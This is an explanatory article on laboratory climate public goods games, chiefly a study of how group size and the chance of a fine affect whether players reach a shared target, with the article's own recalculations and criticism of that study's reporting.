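# Group size and the punishment risk needed for success in climate public goods games

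## How the climate game works

A climate public goods game is a laboratory experiment in which a small group of people, playing for real money, must pay together to prevent a simulated climate disaster. Economists, political scientists and biologists use these games to study why countries find it hard to cooperate to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Every country benefits from a stable climate no matter who pays for it, so each would rather the others paid. The players represent countries, and their contributions represent the cost of cutting emissions. Experimenters can change one rule while keeping the rest fixed, which nobody can do with a real treaty.

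The rules that matter most here are how many players share a target and how likely a player who gives nothing is to be fined. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016) varied both in *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size in collective-risk climate dilemmas* and found that larger groups failed more often unless the fine was almost certain. Their game builds on two simpler ones.

### From public goods to collective risk

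A public good, such as national defence or clean water, benefits everyone, including people who did not help pay for it. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) describes a typical public goods game. Four players receive $10 each and privately choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all four. If everyone puts in everything, each leaves with $15. But a dollar in the pot returns only 37.5 cents to the person who gave it (1.5 divided by 4), so each player earns more by keeping the dollar, whatever the others do. If three players give everything and the fourth free rides, contributing nothing and relying on the others, the three leave with $11.25 each and the free rider with $21.25. If all four free ride, each leaves with the original $10. Real players usually do better than that because most contribute something,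 but contributions tend to fall over repeated rounds as people notice others giving less than they do.

In a threshold public goods game, the group benefits only if its total contributions reach a fixed target. For example, the same four players might start with $10 each and each receive a $10 bonus if the group contributes at least $20. If each gives $5, all leave with $15. If one of them gives nothing instead, the group misses the target, no one gets the bonus, and that player leaves with $10. Free riding still pays if the others make up the difference, but it no longer always pays.

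In a collective-risk dilemma, the threat of a loss replaces the bonus. Players start with money, and if the group misses its target, there is a known probability r, the loss probability, that its members lose everything they kept. The group size, N, is the number of players who share the target. Players don't get their contributions back, even when the group falls short. The sharp target represents a climate tipping point, a level of warming beyond which damage comes suddenly and is hard or impossible to reverse.

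### The 2008 experiment

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced this game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They recruited 180 students in Cologne and Bonn and sorted them into anonymous groups of six, linked by computer. Each student received €40. In each of ten rounds, all six simultaneously chose to give €0, €2 or €4 to a climate account, then saw what the others had given. The target was €120, half of the group's combined €240. If a group reached it, the members kept whatever they had not contributed, and the researchers spent the €120 on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If a group missed it, all its members lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the treatment. Ten groups played each treatment.

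The fair share is the contribution which, if everyone made it, would exactly meet the target. Here it is €20 per player, or €2 a round. A player in a group where everyone gives the fair share keeps the other €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player holds €40 and keeps it with probability 1 − r, so the expected payoff is 40(1 − r). That comes to €4 when r is 0.9, €20 when r is 0.5 and €36 when r is 0.1. The two outcomes are worth the same when

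20 = 40(1 − r), that is, when r = 0.5.

Players break even at a loss probability of one half because the fair share is half of each player's money. If the fair share were only a quarter, they would break even at a probability of one quarter.

### Temptation and coordination

Game theorists predict behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of players' choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The climate game has at least two Nash equilibria when the loss probability is high.

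If nobody else gives, a player with €40 cannot reach the €120 target alone, so anything that player contributes is wasted. Everyone giving nothing is therefore an equilibrium, whatever the probability of loss.

If the other five players give €20 each, €100 in total, and r is 0.9, a player who gives nothing causes the group to miss its target and expects to keep €4, instead of the certain €20 left after giving €20. Giving only a few euros less than €20 is worse still, because the group also fails and the player has less left to keep. Giving more than €20 has no benefit. "Everyone gives the fair share" is therefore also an equilibrium, and in it every player is pivotal, meaning that each one's contribution decides whether the group succeeds. It remains an equilibrium as long as 20 is at least 40(1 − r), the same break-even condition as before. At r = 0.1 it is no longer an equilibrium, because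 a player who stops giving expects €36.

That condition does not depend on group size. Sixty players with a target of €1,200 would each face the same choice between a sure €20 and a gamble on €40. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) concluded more generally that the cooperative equilibrium exists for any finite number of players if the target is all-or-nothing and the risk is high enough. If larger groups do worse, it must be because they have more trouble reaching that equilibrium or staying there.

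The climate game is a coordination problem. Andrews and colleagues compare it to the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both do better by hunting the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the other to help will settle for a hare. Likewise, a player in the climate game who wants to cooperate but expects the others not to has no financial reason to contribute.

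If all six players must do the same, the game has only the two equilibria above, as Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) point out in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) note in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that when players can give different amounts, any division of the burden that hits the target exactly is also an equilibrium, provided that nobody gives too much. Nobody will give so much that they keep less than they could expect from giving nothing and risking the loss, so a contribution cannot exceed €40r. At r = 0.9 the limit is €36, so four players could give €30 each while two give nothing. The four would each keep €10, which is more than the €4 they could expect from taking the risk. The two free riders would each keep all €40, so every player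 would prefer to be one of them. At r = 0.5 the limit falls to €20, and the equal split is the only division that remains an equilibrium.

Many models simplify the game so that each player contributes either a set amount or nothing. The target then becomes the number of contributors required, K. In the example just given, K is 4 and N is 6.

Because the game runs over ten rounds, players can also try to find out who will give in and contribute. Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. When the risk was high, the strategy that came to dominate was to give nothing in the first half of the game and the full fair share in the second. Waiting is a sensible way to avoid contributing to a group that will fail, but it leaves little time to make up a shortfall if someone else doesn't contribute.

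### What the players did

The groups studied by Milinski and colleagues responded to the risk, as the payoffs would suggest, but many responded badly. The figures come from Andrews and colleagues.

| Loss probability | Payoff if everyone gives €20 | Expected payoff if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 | Average collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 | €113 in the five that failed |
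| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 | €92 in all ten |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 | €73 in all ten |

At a 90 percent risk, the failed groups were only €7 short of the target, and a near miss is the worst result a group can get. A player in one of those groups had given about €19 on average and had a one in ten chance of keeping the remaining €21. The expected payoff was therefore roughly €2, half of what a player could expect if nobody gave anything. Players in the groups facing a 10 percent risk also wasted money, giving about €12 each on average towards a target that was not worth reaching in terms of expected earnings.

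At 90 percent risk, about 60 percent of all contributions were the fair €2, and the rest split roughly evenly between €0 and €4. At 50 percent risk, players began with similar choices, but the proportion giving €2 soon fell to about 30 percent, and most of the others gave nothing. Andrews and colleagues think that players who were willing to contribute backed off once they saw that others would not. We should expect this pattern when coordination fails, though some players may simply have been happy to gamble.

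Ten groups per treatment is a small sample, and the success rate at 90 percent risk has varied between experiments. Vicens and colleagues repeated the game with the same rules at a public fair in Barcelona in December 2015, with visitors aged 11 to 73 instead of undergraduates. All 24 valid groups with equal endowments reached the target by giving more than €12 a round from the start, and they stopped once they were safe. The 2008 groups ran behind that pace and tried to catch up. The Barcelona players knew that a successful group's money would pay for planting trees nearby, which may have helped, but the experiment was not designed to isolate the cause. Since the success rate under the same rules can range from half to 100 percent, comparing a small group in one laboratory with a large group in another reveals very little about the effect of size, which has to be tested within a single experiment.

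### When the risk falls gradually

The sharp threshold at €120 simplifies the theory but is unrealistic as climate science, because being slightly over a temperature goal is presumably less dangerous than being far over it. In an experiment published in 2017, researchers tested whether this matters with students from the universities of Kiel and Hamburg. They kept the groups of six, the €40 and the €120 target, but changed how the probability of loss depended on the shortfall. Eleven groups played each version.

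In the cliff version, the loss probability was 90 percent for any total below €120, as in 2008. Seven of the eleven groups reached the target, and the average total was €119.80. In another version, the probability stayed at 90 percent up to €80 and then fell linearly to zero at €120. One group reached the target, and the average was €111.60. In the most gradual version, the probability fell steadily from 90 percent at €0 to zero at €120. No group reached the target, and the average was about €87.

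The incentives explain much of this. In the most gradual version, each euro lowers the group's risk by three quarters of a percentage point, which is worth at most 30 cents to the player who gives it. The first few euros are worth giving because money is unlikely to survive when the group has contributed almost nothing. After that, the cost to the giver outweighs the gain. For six identical players, the equilibrium is just under €4 each, or about €23 for the group, while the total that maximises the group's expected earnings is €113. Hagel and colleagues had found this gap in their analysis of straight-line risk curves, which lack the steep drop at a threshold that makes each contribution pivotal. The students gave far more than the equilibrium predicts, but well short of the total that is best for the group.

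Players in the two gradual versions also earned more, averaging €17.40 and €16.80 against €12.40 with the cliff, where all four groups that missed the target lost everything. With a gradual risk, people contributed less and lost less when they missed the target. Whether that is better depends on whether the aim is to reach the target or to balance the cost of reaching it against the danger.

### Loss probability and punishment risk

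Jiang and colleagues kept the threshold and added a fine, so their game has two separate chances of losing money, which are easy to confuse.

The loss probability, r, applies once, at the end of the game, and only if the group has missed its target. If the loss occurs, every player loses everything, including those who gave their fair share in every round. A player can avoid this risk only by helping the group reach the target.

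The punishment risk, p, is the chance that a player who contributes nothing in a round pays a fine, f, for that round. It applies in every round, whether or not the group eventually succeeds. Any player can avoid the fine by contributing something, whatever the others do. A free rider in a successful group does not face r but may have paid several fines.

In the laboratory, a computer program imposed the fines at random, at the set rate. Outside the laboratory, someone has to impose them. A body that its members fund to fine free riders is called a sanctioning institution.

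Jiang and colleagues set the loss probability at one half in most of their sessions. Reaching the target also took half of each player's money, so this was the break-even point, where everyone contributing a fair share and everyone free riding have the same expected value. Only the fine could then give players a reason, in expected money, to prefer one to the other.

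## An experiment with fines in groups of two, five and ten

Jiang and colleagues ran their game at Wenzhou University in China between July and November 2013. The 720 players were first- and second-year students, 398 men and 322 women, from fifteen subjects including physics, law and advertisement design. In each of 36 sessions, the researchers randomly sorted 20 players into anonymous groups of two, five or ten, which stayed together for the whole game. Each player sat at a computer in a separate cubicle, and at least two teachers made sure that nobody talked. Students who failed a quiz about the rules got 20 yuan for turning up and did not play.

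### The game and the fine

Each player began with 20 units, worth one yuan each, and gave 0, 1 or 2 of them to a climate account in each of ten rounds. The target was 10 units per member, or 20 for a pair, 50 for a group of five and 100 for a group of ten, so the fair share in every group was one unit a round. The loss probability, r, was 0.5 in most sessions.

After each round, a computer program fined players who had given nothing. The fine, f, was always 3 units. The punishment risk, p, varied between sessions from 0 to 1. Imposing a fine cost a further 1 unit, which the whole group split equally, including the fined player. None of this money counted towards the target. In a pair, a fined free rider lost 3.5 units and the partner lost 0.5. In a group of ten, the free rider lost 3.1 units and the other nine lost 0.1 each.

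The players could see p on the screen while they chose. After each round, they saw the group's total for that round, how many members had given nothing, and whether the program had fined anyone.

One quiz question describes a player in a group of five who gives 8 units over the game, while the other four give 41 between them. The group's total is 49, one unit short of the target. The player has also paid two fines, totalling 6 units, and a 0.4-unit share of the cost of imposing them, which leaves 20 − 8 − 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 units. Because the group missed the target, the player has a 50% chance of losing those too.

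In many punishment experiments, players pay to punish one another, so they are tempted to leave it to someone else. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by having the program impose the fines and making everyone pay for them. Their experiment therefore measures how people respond to an existing risk of being fined, not whether a group would agree to set up such a system.

### Contributions without fines and with certain fines

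The results are clearest at the two extremes, p = 0 and p = 1. The averages below are the units given per player over the whole game, so a group that averages 10 has just reached its target. The figure after each ± sign is the standard error, which measures how far the average might be off by chance.

| Group size (N) | Groups in the whole experiment | Average given, no fines | Average given, certain fines |
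|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 7.58 ± 0.39 | 10.00 ± 0.12 |
| 5 | 64 | 4.79 ± 0.33 | 10.15 ± 0.12 |
| 10 | 16 | 4.03 ± 0.29 | 10.25 ± 0.18 |

Without fines, players in pairs gave about three quarters of the fair share, while players in groups of five and ten gave less than half. Most groups missed the target, and larger groups missed it more often. One in ten groups of five succeeded. Milinski's team had found the same rate in Germany for groups of six at the same loss probability, and Jiang and colleagues take the match as a sign that Chinese and German students play alike. But this is a single comparison, and success rates under identical rules have differed greatly between Germany and Spain.

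The drop from pairs to groups of five is 2.8 units, more than five times the standard error of the difference. The further drop from five to ten is 0.8 units, less than twice its standard error, so it could plausibly be due to chance. The no-fine sessions mainly show that pairs behave differently from larger groups. Since the loss probability was at the break-even point, players in the larger groups were not obviously making a mistake by giving little.

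When the fine was certain (p = 1), group size made almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues note that the average rose slightly with group size, from 10 to 10.25, but that gap is only a little larger than its standard error. They report that no group of ten failed at p = 1, whereas some did at every lower value they tried.

Players in pairs contributed an average of exactly 10 units each. A pair needs 20 units to reach the target, so either every pair finished on exactly 20, or some went over and others fell short even though the fine was certain. The nonzero standard error is consistent with both cases, because partners could have split the 20 unevenly.

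### Fines that might not come

At values of p between 0 and 1, players gave more than they did without fines, but for most of the range they did not give enough. Jiang and colleagues show the failure rates for each group size mostly in charts, with few exact numbers. They report that failures fell as p rose, but substantially only when p was high, and that at every value of p below 1 larger groups gave less and failed more often.

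They do report counts of free riding for groups of five. Each count is the number of times a player gave nothing in a round. The last column adds the 3-unit fine to the 1-unit cost of imposing it.

| Punishment risk (p) | Times a player gave nothing | Fines imposed | Share fined | Units lost to fines and their cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 126 | 29 | 23% | 116 |
| 0.4 | 97 | 34 | 35% | 136 |
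| 0.6 | 86 | 43 | 50% | 172 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 16 | 89% | 64 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 16 |

Free riding declined slowly as p rose from 0.2 to 0.6 and then fell by almost four fifths between 0.6 and 0.8. The authors conclude that fines work only when the risk is high, which seems right for groups of five. This is surprising because they calculate that a much lower risk should already have made the fair share the better choice. They attribute this partly to players underestimating their chance of being fined.

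Moderate fines also cost the groups the most. At p = 0.6, the program fined players 43 times and took 172 units out of the groups, more than ten times as much as at p = 1, where almost nobody needed fining. A weak system of fines thus costs everyone, including contributors, and leaves much of the free riding in place.

Even so, players in groups of five earned more on average as p increased, because more of their groups reached the target.

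At a risk of 0.2, players in failing groups of five gave less and less after the halfway point. At a higher risk, they kept giving to the end, although they gave less in the last rounds. Jiang and colleagues think that these players were trying to avoid further fines. If so, some of the contributions that fines prompted were wasted, because the groups still missed the target. As in the 2008 experiment, players in a group that narrowly missed the target could expect only about half of what they would have had if nobody had contributed or been fined.

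### Why high contributors disappeared

Jiang and colleagues sorted players' behaviour into free riding (giving 0 units), the fair share (1 unit) and high contributions (2 units). As p rose, free riding became rarer at every group size, the fair share became more common, and high contributions became rarer. In groups of ten, when fines were certain, 87 percent of players gave the fair share, and the proportions of free riders and high contributors were at their lowest.

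The authors suggest that players may have noticed that one unit a round was the least they could give without risking a fine, and that the group would reach the target if everyone gave that much. They later added another possible explanation, that generous players saw that the group was likely to succeed and cut back. Either could be right, because players were not asked for their reasons. Under both explanations, there is less need to give 2 when fewer people give 0.

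This shift probably helps to explain why a fine had to be nearly certain in larger groups. When everyone gives exactly one unit a round, the group only just reaches its target, so if one player skips one round, the group fails unless someone else gives an extra unit. If every player gives nothing in 5 percent of rounds, independently of the others, the chance that at least one member skips a given round is about 10 percent in a pair, 23 percent in a group of five and 40 percent in a group of ten. A larger group has more members who could make up the gap, but one of them has to choose to, and high fines leave fewer people in the habit of giving 2.

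Fines that are certain remove the coordination problem that makes the climate game hard. If p is 1, a player who gives nothing loses at least 3 units to save 1, so giving one unit is better whatever the others do, even if the group is bound to fail. If every member gives one unit in all ten rounds just to avoid fines, the group reaches its target exactly. This works for a pair and would work for a group of a thousand, because nobody has to trust anyone else.

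The size of the fine matters as well as its certainty. At p = 1, a student who never gave anything would have run out of money by the seventh round at the latest. The experiment never varied f, so it provides no evidence on whether a smaller fine would have worked if it were certain, or whether a much larger one would have worked at p = 0.6.

### How many groups of ten there were

The claim that only fines imposed with certainty prevented failure in groups of ten depends on only 16 groups. Jiang and colleagues state that their results come from 232 groups, but they list 120 groups of two, 64 of five and 16 of ten, which add up to 200. The total of 200 is almost certainly right, because those groups contain 240 + 320 + 160 = 720 players. That matches both the number who took part and the 36 sessions of 20 players.

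The charts compare the three group sizes at four values of p, so the sixteen groups of ten come to four groups, or 40 players, at each value. The printed averages support this. Players could give only whole units, so the unrounded average of 4.025 units for groups of ten without fines requires 40 players or a multiple of 40.

All four groups of ten succeeded at p = 1, which is weak evidence that failure is rare. If each group had a 50 percent chance of failing, all four would succeed about 6 percent of the time. If the chance were 20 percent, all four would succeed 41 percent of the time. At lower values of p, each failed group of ten raised the failure rate by 25 percentage points, so a difference between two neighbouring bars in the chart could come from a single group, or even from one student who gave nothing in the last round.

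The standard errors may also be too small. Players in the same group see the same running total and react to each other, so their choices are not independent. It is safer to treat each group as one observation, which would leave four observations for groups of ten. Jiang and colleagues do not state whether they did this or counted individual players. If they counted players, the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows, and the difference between groups of five and ten is even more doubtful.

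The steps between values of p are also wide. The highest value below 1 that the paper reports is 0.8. If groups of ten failed at 0.8 and succeeded at 1, the risk they needed could lie anywhere between the two, so the data would not show that only p = 1 works.

### What the failure rate measures

Some of the difference in failure rates would appear even if people behaved the same way in groups of every size. Average contributions vary more between small groups than between large ones, so when people typically give less than the fair share, a small group is more likely to reach the target by luck.

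If players gave 8 units on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and chose independently, about 17 percent of pairs would reach the target, but only about 2 percent of groups of ten. If the average were 11 instead, 68 percent of pairs and 85 percent of groups of ten would succeed. A rising failure rate therefore does not by itself show that larger groups make people less cooperative. The average contribution is better evidence, and it did fall with group size when there were no fines.

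Group size also changed what players could find out. In a pair, each player could work out what the other had given by subtracting their own contribution from the total. In a group of ten, a player learned only how many members had given nothing, not who they were. Students in pairs may have cooperated more because they could respond to one person, as two people who play repeatedly often do. The experiment cannot separate this from the effect of group size itself, because the information players had always changed with group size.

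Jiang and colleagues interpret the results as experimental support for Mancur Olson, an economist who argued in the 1960s that large groups struggle to provide shared benefits. They summarize his reasoning as being that a free rider in a large group is more likely to go unnoticed. The results without fines fit his prediction that larger groups struggle more. But unnoticed free riding cannot explain why fines failed in the larger groups at p = 0.8 or below, because the program detected every free rider and fined them at the same rate in a group of ten as in a pair. One possible explanation is the small number of spare contributions.

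Without fines, students in pairs gave much more than students in groups of five or ten. Free riding in groups of five dropped sharply once p reached 0.8, and the few groups of ten that faced a certain fine all succeeded. The authors infer that the required punishment risk rises with group size, and they base advice for climate negotiators on this rule. The inference is reasonable, but finding the required risk for each size would take many more groups at closely spaced values of p.

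### Other loss probabilities

Jiang and colleagues also ran sessions with the loss probability r at 0.2 and 0.8 to check that their findings did not depend on it. They conclude that the results are robust, but the check is weak and may not cover the group-size results at all.

The experiment's few printed failure rates come from the journal version, *Deterrence through punishment can resolve collective risk dilemmas in carbon emission games* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). At a punishment risk of 0.2, the failure rate was 0.6 when r was 0.2, 0.35 when r was 0.5, and 0.3 when r was 0.8. The paper does not give the group size for these rates, but it can hardly have been ten, because a rate of 0.35, even after rounding, requires at least 17 groups and the experiment had only 16 groups of ten. Five is also unlikely, because the paper describes the target as almost unreachable for groups of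 five at that risk. The rates are probably for pairs. If so, the experiment provides no evidence that the effect of group size would be the same at another loss probability.

The authors suggest that the rate barely improved between r = 0.5 and r = 0.8 because free riders became more selfish once the danger was high. But if there were 20 pairs at each setting, which would produce all three rates exactly, the difference between 0.35 and 0.3 is one pair.

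The statistical tests in the 2016 supplement are hard to interpret. They are Kruskal-Wallis tests, which use rankings to judge whether several sets of results differ by more than chance would explain. The supplement lists "degrees of freedom" such as 0.5915 and 0.13765, but degrees of freedom in this test must be whole numbers, because they depend on how many sets are compared. The fractions may be mislabeled p-values. In that case, none of the six tests would be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

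### Average earnings that are too high

The reported earnings are also hard to reconcile with the rules. Students received 32.2 yuan on average, including 20 yuan for turning up, so the game itself paid an average of 12.2 yuan.

A group that reaches its target has contributed at least half its money, so its members keep at most 10 units each on average. A group that misses keeps up to 20 units each, but at r = 0.5 it loses them half the time, so its members can also expect at most 10. Fines only reduce these amounts. An average of 12.2 would therefore require either considerable luck or many sessions at r = 0.2, but most sessions used 0.5.

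The error may be in how the authors reported the payments, and it doesn't necessarily affect the contribution data. But together with the miscounted groups and mislabelled tests, it makes the raw data more important than usual. According to the 2023 version, they are available on request.

### The journal version and later experiments

The paper appeared in the journal *Chaos* in April 2023, almost ten years after the sessions, with a partly different list of authors. It reports the same experiment, with identical averages and the same total of 232 groups. The main additions are the failure rates at other loss probabilities and a closer analysis of deterrence. For punishment risks up to 0.6, players in groups of five contributed something about 70 percent of the time, and the share rose sharply at 0.8.

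The conclusion about group size is less clear in this version. According to the abstract, larger groups require larger fines, although every fine in the experiment was 3 units and only the risk of paying it varied. The discussion describes the results as robust to different group sizes. Both statements can be defended, since fines helped at every size and larger groups needed a higher risk, but each alone would give a different impression of the finding.

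No other team seems to have repeated the experiment with its fines. *Reducing the bystander effect via decreasing group size* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to a replication, but it has the same lead author and university and covers only the sessions without fines. It used the same endowment, target and loss probability with 40 pairs and four groups of 20, in sessions held between March 2013 and December 2014. Half of the pairs failed, with an average contribution of about 8.8 units. All four groups of 20 failed, with an average of about 5.4.

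This supports the main contrast, since pairs gave far more than a large group did and succeeded far more often. It does not support a steady decline with size, because players in groups of 20 gave more on average than players in groups of five or ten did in the 2016 paper. The pairs also gave over a unit more than the earlier pairs, under what appear to be the same rules. These differences give some idea of how much results can vary between sets of sessions at a single university, and they are as large as the gap between groups of five and ten.

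The reporting has similar problems here. Jiang, Gao and colleagues count 80 participants, but 40 pairs and four groups of 20 would require 160. They also give average earnings of 32.2 yuan, the same figure as in the 2016 paper. That would be a remarkable coincidence, given that half the players were in groups that all missed the target.

A much larger experiment helps show whether group size matters in other games with punishment. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people online to play public goods games under 360 sets of conditions, in groups of 2 to 20. They varied fourteen features at once, including group size, and trained statistical models to predict how well groups would do with punishment in games not used for training. Whether players could talk to each other was by far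 the most useful feature for prediction. They do not single out group size as important, and the impact of a punishment relative to its cost was the least useful feature.

Those results do not contradict the Wenzhou experiment. They come from games with no target and no threat of collective loss, in which players decided for themselves whether to punish, whereas the Wenzhou fines were imposed at a fixed, published rate. But the comparison suggests that the ban on talking, which the Wenzhou sessions enforced at every group size, may have mattered more than the experiment could show, because a group of ten that cannot talk has to rely on the fine to get its members to contribute.

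## How likely a fine must be before contributing pays

A player in the Wenzhou game who cared only about money would find a fine worth avoiding once the punishment risk reached about 30 percent, far below the level at which the students' behaviour changed.

### The break-even risk

Take one player in one round. Giving the fair share costs 1 unit for certain. Giving nothing costs 3 units with probability p, plus the player's own part of the 1-unit cost of imposing the fine, which is 1/N in a group of N. The player also helps to pay for fines on other members, but that cost is the same whatever this player does. So a round of free riding has an expected cost of

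p(3 + 1/N).

Contributing is cheaper when this exceeds 1, which happens when

p > N/(3N + 1).

| Group size (N) | Break-even punishment risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.323 |
| Extremely large | 0.333 |

The break-even risk rises with group size because a fined player in a larger group passes more of the fine's cost on to the others. It cannot exceed one third, because above that risk the 3-unit fine alone makes free riding cost more than contributing.

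The experiment used punishment risks from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and the break-even risk for every group size lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A player who went by expected money would therefore free ride at 0.2 and contribute at 0.4, whether in a pair or in a group of ten. If larger groups gave less at the same punishment risk, differences in the break-even risk cannot explain it.

With a fine of f units and a group of N players, the break-even risk is 1/(f + 1/N). In a group of five, doubling the fine from 3 to 6 units would halve the break-even risk to about 0.16. If the fine were certain, it would only have to exceed 0.8 units, much less than the 3 units used.

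### Why the loss probability cancels

The calculation leaves out the loss probability, r. This makes no difference for most players, though it looks like an oversight because r was 0.5 in most sessions.

Suppose a player in a group of five has 12 units before the last round, p is 0.4, and the group is certain to miss its target. If the player gives 1 unit, they have 11 left and can expect to keep half, or 5.5. If they give nothing, an expected fine of 1.28 leaves them with 10.72, and they can expect to keep half of that, or 5.36. Giving is better by 0.14 units. If the group is instead certain to succeed, the player keeps everything, so giving leaves 11 units and giving nothing leaves an expected 10.72, which makes giving better by 0.28.

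The danger halves both the value of the saved unit and the cost of the fine, so it doesn't change which choice is better. A player with W units who keeps a fraction m of them on average compares m(W − 1) from contributing with m(W − p(3 + 1/N)) from not contributing, and m cancels. It cancels only if the player's contribution doesn't affect whether the group succeeds. A pivotal player also protects the rest of their money by giving, so they may have reason to give without any fine. Players are less likely to be pivotal in larger groups, so group size could still matter.

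When p is above the break-even risk, giving 1 unit in a round is better than giving nothing, whether the group is heading for success or failure. In theory, a one-in-three risk of a fine is enough to remove the coordination problem for a group of any size, just as a guaranteed fine does, but the students evidently did not see it that way.

### The bound printed in the paper

Jiang and colleagues give a different formula. They say that free riding is the better strategy as long as p is at most

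N(1 − r)/(3N + 1).

At r = 0.5, this is half the break-even risk in the table, or 0.143 for a pair and 0.161 for a group of ten.

To find this threshold, they compare a group in which everyone free rides for all ten rounds with one in which everyone gives the fair share. Each free rider has an expected payoff of 20 − 10p(3 + 1/N), and each contributor has one of 10. Setting these equal gives the N/(3N + 1) derived above. They then multiply by 1 − r, because free riders in a failed group keep their money only with that probability.

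The printed bound does not follow from this comparison. If all N players free ride, the program imposes pN fines a round on average, not p. Each fine costs the group 1 unit, so each player's part of the cost is p a round rather than p/N. Every player therefore loses 3p + p = 4p a round, or 40p over the game. The loss probability also applies to whatever is left after the fines, so it should multiply the whole payoff. The correct comparison is between

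(1 − r)(20 − 40p) and 10.

At r = 0.5, the left side is 10 − 20p, so a group in which everyone contributes does better at any punishment risk above zero. At r = 0.2, it does better once p exceeds 0.1875. Group size does not affect either threshold. Jiang and colleagues did not publish this correction; it is calculated here from the rules of their game.

The printed bound would be correct if players paid fines from a separate account that the disaster could not touch. A free rider in a group bound to miss its target would then keep the saved unit only with probability 1 − r but pay every fine in full. In the Wenzhou game, players paid fines from the same money that the disaster could wipe out.

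Even when corrected, the comparison of two uniform groups shows only that everyone would be better off if all contributed. It doesn't establish what a single player should do, because no player controls the other members. For a player who expects the group to fail regardless, the probability of a fine must exceed N/(3N + 1) before contributing pays.

The choice of formula changes which behaviour needs explaining. Under the printed bound, free riding was a mistake at p = 0.2 in groups of every size. Under the break-even risk for a single player, N/(3N + 1), free riding at p = 0.2 was still the cheaper choice for anyone who was not pivotal. In a group of five, it saved 1 unit at an expected cost of 0.64. The remaining puzzle is why so many students still gave nothing at 0.4 and 0.6.

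One result does seem to support the printed bound, which implies that a smaller punishment risk is enough when the danger of loss is greater. The failure rate at p = 0.2 fell as r rose. But it could also have fallen because a pivotal player has more to protect when r is high. The rates probably come from pairs, where one partner's choice often decides the outcome.

### What the free riders expected

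Jiang and colleagues suggest that players misjudged their chance of being fined. Each time a player gave nothing, the computer asked them whether they expected a fine, yes or no, before revealing the outcome. The table shows the answers from groups of five players alongside what free riding actually cost.

| Punishment risk (p) | Times a player gave nothing | Times that player expected a fine | Share expecting a fine | Expected cost of giving nothing, in units |
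|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 126 | 16 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 97 | 21 | 22% | 1.28 |
| 0.6 | 86 | 19 | 22% | 1.92 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 6 | 33% | 2.56 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 3.20 |

The paper takes the share of students who expected a fine as the perceived risk, which is below the true risk p at every level. The perceived risk fits the students' behaviour well. For a group of five, the break-even risk is 31 percent, and the perceived risk passes that figure between p = 0.6 and p = 0.8, where free riding fell from 86 cases to 18. On this reading, the students responded to the break-even risk but compared it with their own low estimate of p.

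The match is weaker than it looks, because the computer asked only free riders. Players who expected a fine had a good reason to contribute, and contributing excluded them from the question. If 70 of 100 players expected a fine and contributed, and 7 of the 30 who gave nothing also expected one, the measured risk perception would be 23 percent, although 77 of the 100 expected a fine. The average belief among all players in Wenzhou could have been close to the true risk, or even above it.

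A yes-or-no answer is also a poor measure of a probability. A player who knows that the risk is 40 percent should answer no when asked whether a fine is coming. If everyone reasoned like that, the share answering yes would be zero at 0.2 and 0.4 and 100 percent from 0.6 upwards. So the low shares at 0.2 and 0.4 are not evidence that players underestimated the risk. The evidence is better at 0.6 and 0.8, where a fine was more likely than not and most free riders still said that they did not expect one. But they answered after making their choice, and some may have been defending it. At 0.8 the share is based on only 18 answers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 59 percent. At p = 1, one of the four answers was no, even though the screen showed that a fine was certain.

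Jiang and colleagues also conclude from these answers that most players "are not risk-averse". This conclusion confuses what people believe about the odds with how they feel about risk. A risk-averse player may still free ride if they wrongly think they won't be punished.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require players to misjudge the odds, is that people make more mistakes when mistakes cost them less. At p = 0.4, giving nothing in a group of five cost a player on average 0.28 units a round more than contributing, or about a quarter of a yuan. In a group bound to fail, the difference was half that. At p = 0.8, the average difference was 1.56 units, more than five times as much as at p = 0.4. Players who were tired, hopeful or annoyed with their group could ignore the small difference more easily than the large one. The experiment does not show whether this explanation or the paper's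 own is correct, and both may be partly right.

Testing this explanation would require asking every player what they expect before they choose, and paying them for accurate answers. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) did this in *Opening the Black Box*, using a different game with 675 participants in groups of three. One player in each group could take 1,500 points meant for a charity. Another chose the chance of detection, from 25 to 85 percent. The potential taker knew the size of the penalty but not the chance of detection, and guessed that chance for each of four possible penalties. A correct guess could earn 2,000 points.

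When someone had deliberately chosen the penalty, higher penalties came with higher chances of detection. Potential takers did not expect this, and on average they guessed about the same chance of detection for the lowest penalty, 100 points, as for the highest, 1,900. In Wenzhou the screen displayed p, so players had less to guess, and misperception is a less obvious explanation there than it would be in a country where nobody publishes the odds of getting caught.

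### Likelihood against size

A fine deters people through its expected cost, so a government could in theory make up for a low punishment risk with a large fine. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a 10 percent chance of losing 10 units is as bad as a certain loss of 1. The standard version of this argument comes from Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money.

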